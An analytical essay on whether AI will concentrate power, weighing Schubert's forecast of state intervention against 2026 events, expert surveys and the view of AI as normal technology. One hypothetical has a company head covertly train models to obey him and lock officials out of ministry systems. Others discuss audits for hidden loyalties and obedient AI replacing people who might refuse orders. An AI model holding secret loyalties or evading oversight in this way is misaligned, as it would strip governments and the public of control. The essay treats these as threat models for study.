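Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the proposal should be compared with the alternatives, which may be worse, rather than with a perfectly stable world. That is a fair defence of the policy, but it doesn't make the prediction more likely to be true. States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. If an AI project recovered as quickly, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly.

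### How well the prediction held up

| Event | What the centre could do | What limited it | Did the weaker side adjust in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Remove both models from the market in a day | The order did not cover training or foreign models | Yes, with more safeguards and close contact, but this did not prevent the order |
| Military use of Claude, from February 2026 | Exclude Anthropic from defence work | Anthropic's refusal, a court ruling against the boycott, and demand for its models within government | No, it refused and accepted the penalty |
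| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Bring six companies to sign a voluntary accord | Probably unwillingness, perhaps a lack of legal authority over training | OpenAI paused part of its training, but its reasons are hard to separate |
| Chip controls, from 2022 | Deny China the best chips | Chinese retaliation, American sales interests and redesigned chips | Yes, Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits |
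| A bid for dominance through AI (predicted) | Sabotage the rival's project | Poor information and the chance of recovery or war | Only if sabotage seems likely enough to succeed |

The events of June are the best evidence for Schubert's prediction. Officials said they were acting on a security threat, and they got their way at once. The military dispute tests the prediction less directly, because the department was worried about its supplier's conditions rather than AI progress itself. The dispute is better evidence about his more general claim, and it suggests that the government can do a great deal to a company but cannot always make it cooperate.

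How much the record supports Schubert depends mostly on what officials thought after the Hugging Face attack. Suppose his view implies an 80% chance that the government will use compulsion when it sees an AI threat, and the opposite view, that companies will keep their usual freedom, implies a 20% chance. Someone who started out finding the two views equally plausible should put 80% on Schubert's after June. If officials also saw a serious threat in July and chose not to compel anyone, that person should return to 50%. If officials saw no such threat, July provides little evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 80%.

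The government was probably concerned about the danger but not frightened by it. It put its intelligence director in charge of AI, but gave companies three months to hire an auditor. These events all happened under one president with strong and changeable views about AI companies, so they are a poor guide to how often other governments would act similarly.

In June the executive branch issued an order against Anthropic without a vote in Congress, a hearing or detailed reasons. Two months later a federal court found that the executive branch had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. There is no public evidence that the June order was also a punishment, and the government lifted it once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. But the order covered only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic says several rivals' models could do the same things. A power that officials can use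 this quickly and with so little explanation is useful in an emergency, but it would be just as useful to a president who wanted to discipline AI companies for other reasons.

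## Whether reasoning from normal times misses the risk from AI

Someone who accepts Schubert's account could argue that analysts underestimate how concentrated power would become with advanced AI. On this argument, analysts judge AI's political effects by how governments and companies behave now. Central power looks weaker than it is because governments hold back in ordinary times, and advanced AI would end ordinary times. Schubert himself does not go nearly that far. He says that governments would abandon hands-off policies in extreme circumstances, but he does not say how few people would end up in charge.

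There is some evidence that analysts reason from present conduct. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, those who expected a late restriction argued that governments typically regulate how people use AI, not whether a company may release it, and that companies' own restraint makes state action unnecessary. Both arguments use present conduct as a guide to the future. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to powers that the EU was due to gain in August 2026, and so considered what a government could do, as Schubert recommends.

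A 2025 workshop gives a rough idea of how much weight specialists put on recent history. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a US government project would build and acquire the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports an average answer of 34%. The organisers had also calculated what share of 35 American innovations came from government-led projects. The share was 23% for past AI systems, 40% for general-purpose technologies, 57% for dual-use technologies, 63% for ambitious scientific projects and 78% for megaprojects. Giving past AI systems 70% of the weight and the other four groups 30% between them would produce an answer of 34%. The participants' estimates hardly changed after they saw and discussed these figures.

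That may have been good judgement. Several participants thought the government would prefer to support private companies, lacked its own expertise, or would move too slowly. But the figures suggest they relied more on how AI has developed so far than on how governments have treated other important technologies.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Some central powers aren't visible in present conduct, such as American influence over which countries seek nuclear weapons, but nobody has measured how often this happens, and Truman and Yoon both had less power in a crisis than their offices suggested. Whether advanced AI would end ordinary times depends on whether that means frightening officials or replacing the people rulers rely on. The June 2026 order shows that one worrying report can be enough to frighten officials, while replacing those people could take decades without frightening anyone.

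### Two takeovers of the same strong state

Suppose the head of an AI company has secretly trained its models to obey him, and several ministries use them. The models lock officials out of their systems, and he issues demands. Without needing a new law or agency, the government cuts the power to his data centres, freezes the company's accounts and arrests him. His engineers, who never agreed to the plan, help restore the old systems. An analyst who had judged the government's power by how rarely it interfered with AI companies would have overestimated the company head's chances of success.

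Now suppose the company's head follows the law and the president doesn't. The president wants models that obey him personally. When the company refuses, he cuts the power to its data centres and freezes its accounts, claiming that the company threatens national security. Its competitors see this and accept his terms. The same analyst would have expected the companies to resist, and so would have underestimated the danger.

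Whether a strong state is safer depends on how likely and how harmful each kind of takeover is. Suppose a company takeover and the capture of a strong state would each do 10 units of harm, and the capture of a weak state would do 4. Suppose also that a strong state cuts the chance of a company takeover from 4% to 1%, and that the chance of capture is *c* for either state. The expected harm is 0.1 + 10*c* with a strong state and 0.4 + 4*c* with a weak one, so the strong state is safer only if *c* is below 5%. The threshold would be lower if a more powerful office attracted more people who wanted to misuse it.

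Safeguards against one kind of takeover can make another kind easier. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Rose Hadshar gave the example of audits that check AI models for hidden loyalties. These audits would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they would also remove any off switch that a well-meaning company had hidden in its systems in case a government used them to seize power. A secret off switch is a poor safeguard, though, since everyone would have to trust whoever controlled it.

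A government fighting a rogue company would have its own officials and most of the public on its side, but a president using the same powers to make himself a dictator might not. If much of a state's strength in a crisis comes from consent, someone who captures the state gets control of its laws and money but may not get people's cooperation. Capturing a strong state would be much more dangerous if AI could do the work of people who refuse to cooperate.

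### Correcting the present does not settle the future

Even if we knew exactly who holds power now, we would not know how AI will change that. 80,000 Hours mentions that the printing press helped to shift power from the Church to city merchants, and that factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. An observer in 1450 who noticed how often princes quietly deferred to the Church would have understood Europe better than one who counted only the Church's open interventions, but might still have predicted the next century less accurately.

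Suppose an analyst thinks the US government would win 50% of serious disputes with AI companies, and Schubert persuades her that the true figure is 70%. If advanced AI then makes the government so dependent on a few suppliers that the figure falls to 40%, her old estimate will be closer to the new figure than her corrected one. If AI instead frees the government from staff who now slow it down, and the figure rises to 90%, her corrected estimate will be closer.

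Schubert's own method has this problem. He wants people to reason from crises instead of ordinary times, but in all the crises he describes, governments relied on human soldiers, officials and workers. The Second World War may therefore be a poor guide to a government with millions of AI workers, just as a quiet year is a poor guide to a war.

Specialists disagree about whether AI will concentrate power or disperse it. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal describe a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that received 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on a scale from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens. About 46% leaned towards concentration and 54% towards diffusion. Only 10% were near the middle, so opinion was sharply divided, although respondents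 also expressed considerable uncertainty about their predictions. More than 60% thought the nationalisation of a leading laboratory, or a serious accident, would concentrate the technology.

Their answers concern who can build the best AI, which isn't the same as who has power. Nearly 70% expected AI laboratories to gain more political leverage than any other non-state actor, but a laboratory can gain more leverage than charities and banks and still become weaker relative to the government. Another CFR article on the survey reports that respondents also feared laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Schubert might call this fear extrapolation from normalcy. However, a company that captures its regulator doesn't need to be stronger than the state, because it only needs the right officials to use the state's power on its behalf.

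### Concentration without a crisis

In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar described how a few people could come to run the United States while elections continued. Small groups within the parties would choose the candidates, relying more and more on AI systems owned by big technology companies. These systems would favour politicians who approved of the companies. Nobody would have a job, so candidates would compete over what the state handed out, and voters would go along with this because they were getting richer. A few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment, and would shape people's opinions on questions such as whether AI systems deserve rights.

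Schubert's advice to look at crises would not reveal this arrangement, because nothing would happen that anyone felt a need to resist. An analyst who waited for a cancelled election before worrying might never worry, even as voters lost power. Suppose voters get their way in 60% of their disputes with AI companies, and this share falls by two percentage points a year. Twenty years later they get their way in only 20%, although no year was much worse than the one before. Schubert's warning against judging power by visible decisions would still be useful, since it would lead an analyst to ask why no candidate ever proposed breaking up the companies.

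Qureshi found it hard to believe that people who had campaigned for decades to win political power would let economic forces take it away. Hadshar didn't expect Americans to lose the vote either, but in her scenario it matters less. A better objection is that other powerful people would notice. Most of today's elites would also lose out if a tiny group took control, and they are much better organised than the public. Hadshar doesn't rely on this, because she has not seen powerful people become sensible in the past when faced with the prospect of a terrible outcome.

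She also said that she worries more about deliberate attempts to gain power than about drift, and that deliberate attempts are probably what will happen. If so, a completely invisible loss of power is less likely, because people who scheme quarrel, talk to journalists and get caught.

A loss of power that nobody can see is hard to distinguish from no loss. Pluralists made a similar complaint about claims of hidden elites in New Haven. The scenario therefore needs a prediction that an analyst could check before the loss was complete. One candidate is where courts and newspapers get their information. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that journalists and judges will have to use AI to keep up. Her scenario would be more plausible if they all came to depend on one or two suppliers whose systems nobody outside could test for bias, and less plausible if they used several competing systems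 that independent auditors had checked.

### What the absence of coups can show

80,000 Hours accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. This is a good reason to doubt any particular story about a takeover. Suppose 30 mature democracies had each gone 50 years without a successful coup, making 1,500 country-years. If the true risk were 0.2% per country each year, the chance of seeing no successful coups in that time would be only about 5%. So the risk per country would probably be below 0.2% a year, or below about 2% over a decade.

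But the calculation assumes future attempts will resemble past ones. A coup requires someone who wants to try it, people willing to help, and opponents who fail to stop it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody in a position to attempt a coup wants to, a 2% chance that enough soldiers and officials agree to help, and a 25% chance that the attempt then succeeds. The risk of a successful coup is then 1 in 20,000 a year. If obedient machines replaced all the helpers, it would rise to 1 in 400.

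The same 1 in 20,000 could arise if willing helpers were easy to find but the chance of anyone trying was only 0.02% a year. In that case, machines would make no difference to the risk. A clean record fits both explanations equally well. The shortage of helpers may also cause the shortage of plotters, because ambitious people who expect soldiers to refuse have no reason to begin. This is the rule of anticipated reactions again, and it implies that obedient machines might lead more people to plot.

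Some coups have needed very few participants. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and 10 carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. 80,000 Hours cites the scholar Singh, who sees coups as coordination games in which plotters can succeed by preventing everyone else from organising against them. The plotters in Dahomey and Ghana still needed thousands of people to stand aside. Mature democracies may be safe partly because too many people there would refuse to stand aside. A small force of machines wouldn't change this unless it could defeat, deceive or replace those people.

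Past coups remain a good guide to the risk while armies and ministries consist mostly of people who can refuse orders. They become a worse guide as AI systems that obey a few leaders replace those people. They should stay useful for longer in comparing the risk between countries, since an army with a strong tradition of staying out of politics is likely to be more careful about whom its AI systems obey.

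Qureshi pointed out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both collapsed. Hadshar replied that rivals played a large part, by conquering Nazi Germany and outcompeting the Soviet Union. A regime that dominated the whole world would have no such rivals, so the fall of past dictatorships may not be good evidence that it would fall too.

Forecasters already expect AI to raise the risk to democracies. In the Forecasting Research Institute panel, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. If AI progress is rapid, though, the median expert saw a 25% chance of at least two more and a 5% chance of at least three more.

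These answers may still rely too much on reasoning from normal times. If the eight democracies in the top ten each had the same, independent risk of becoming authoritarian, a 25% chance that at least two would do so implies a risk of about 12% for each. The chance of at least three would then be about 6%, close to the experts' 5%. But a technology that threatened all eight at once would make them more likely to become authoritarian together, so the chance of three or more should be higher. The 25% and 5% are medians that may come from different people, so this is only a hint that the panel thought about each country separately.

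### The case for treating AI as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued for reasoning from ordinary times in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. Political and economic effects depend mostly on adoption, which usually takes decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, not just replace steam engines with motors. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

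Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI systems, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking them. If they are right, courts, legislatures and voters will have time to respond, as they did to earlier technologies. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those developers' security. An analyst who fears concentrated power could therefore help to cause it by persuading a government that AI is an emergency.

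One reply is that a whole economy may take decades to reorganise, but someone seizing power needs AI in only a few places, such as the army and the intelligence services. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that mistakes are especially dangerous in these places, so adoption there should be slow. But competition between countries may speed it up. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast from the website Metaculus of a 30% chance that, by 2030, a G20 country will field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop.

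Governments can also treat a technology as a security threat before it has changed the economy much. In June 2026, officials acted because of what a model might let hackers do, regardless of how quickly ordinary businesses were adopting it.

Another reply is that experts' forecasts about AI have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions the institute's 2025 finding that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known tests. This is a problem for anyone who expects technical progress to stall, but much less of one for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a test score doesn't show whether a ministry has changed how it works.

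Their argument is more convincing about how fast AI will change politics than about whether it will concentrate power. The printing press and the factory machine were normal technologies in their sense, and both moved power from one group to another. Slow change gives institutions time to respond, but they will use it only if somebody notices the need. Hadshar's scenario, in which elections gradually stop mattering, could happen even with a technology that spread as slowly as electricity.

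### How the earlier forecasts have done

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest early forecast of state control. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence. Buteau points out in *Situational Awareness is the AI acceleration thesis in one place* that Aschenbrenner did not necessarily mean nationalisation. That makes the forecast more plausible but harder to score, since a generous judge might count a voluntary accord with regular meetings as such a project.

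Some of the early criticism of Aschenbrenner concerned his timing. Kannegieter (2024) argued that the claim that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But a government can intervene before AGI arrives, so Aschenbrenner could be right about state intervention even if Kannegieter's criticism is correct.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports two other forecasts from 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted a close partnership between the government and the leading AI company, while Metaculus users thought a government project was unlikely. None of these forecasts has reached its deadline.

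| Forecast | What it predicted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert, 2023 | The US government will act if it sees AI progress as a security threat | Supported by the June order, but July is unclear |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No publicly known project, but still open |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, 2025 | By 2027, government control over the leading company's main training and deployment decisions | The government briefly restricted one company's models, with no known control over training |
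| Metaculus, 2025 | A 13% chance that transformative AI comes from a government project | Open |
| Workshop, 2025 | A 34% chance that a US government project builds the first AI to speed up research tenfold, if an American developer does so by 2035 | Open |

Most of these forecasts are about who will build advanced AI, whereas the US government has so far shown its power mainly by stopping a company from selling it. The workshop's participants gave only a 3% chance that the government would legally compel a company to build the system, and nothing in 2026 shows that they were wrong. But a state can have a great deal of power over an industry without running it, so someone who correctly predicts that there will be no government project could still badly underestimate the government's power over AI.

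Something similar happened to the Forecasting Research Institute panel, whose survey closed on 10 June, two days before the order to Anthropic. The median expert had given a 25% chance that the government would prevent a model's release by 2028. The order did not count because it came after the models' release. The forecast remained unresolved, although the government had just done much of what many panellists thought was years away.

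Expertise may not help much with such questions. *Long range subjective probability* examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would seek nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. A specialist can follow a weapons programme for years, but a border may move because a government suddenly collapses. Predictions about AI and state power depend on both technical programmes and sudden political decisions.

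### Questions that catch errors in both directions

An analyst who worries that she is relying too much on ordinary times, or has overcorrected, can ask herself the following questions.

1. What would this company do if it were certain that the government would not respond? If it would release its models much sooner, a count of government interventions understates the government's power. If it would behave exactly as it does now, its restraint is no evidence of that power.

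2. Does the government already have the law, staff and money for what I expect it to do, and would its officials carry out the order? An analyst who has never looked for old emergency powers will probably underestimate it. One who assumes that it could repeat the mobilisation of 1942 will probably overestimate it.

3. Who exactly would make the decision? Replacing "the government" with the name of an office is a useful test. If the forecast then sounds absurd because Congress or the courts would object, it probably exaggerated how united the government is. If it still sounds plausible, a few people may already have more power than the analyst had noticed.

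4. How many people could still stop this by refusing to help, and is the number falling? While it remains in the thousands, the historical rarity of coups is reassuring. A steady fall would be a warning even if elections went ahead as usual.

5. What response does my forecast assume? *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends stating this openly, because a frightening forecast can lead people to prevent what it describes. Suppose one analyst puts the risk of a takeover at 30% and another puts it at 5%. They may agree completely, if the first is assuming that nobody acts and the second that Congress soon requires independent audits.
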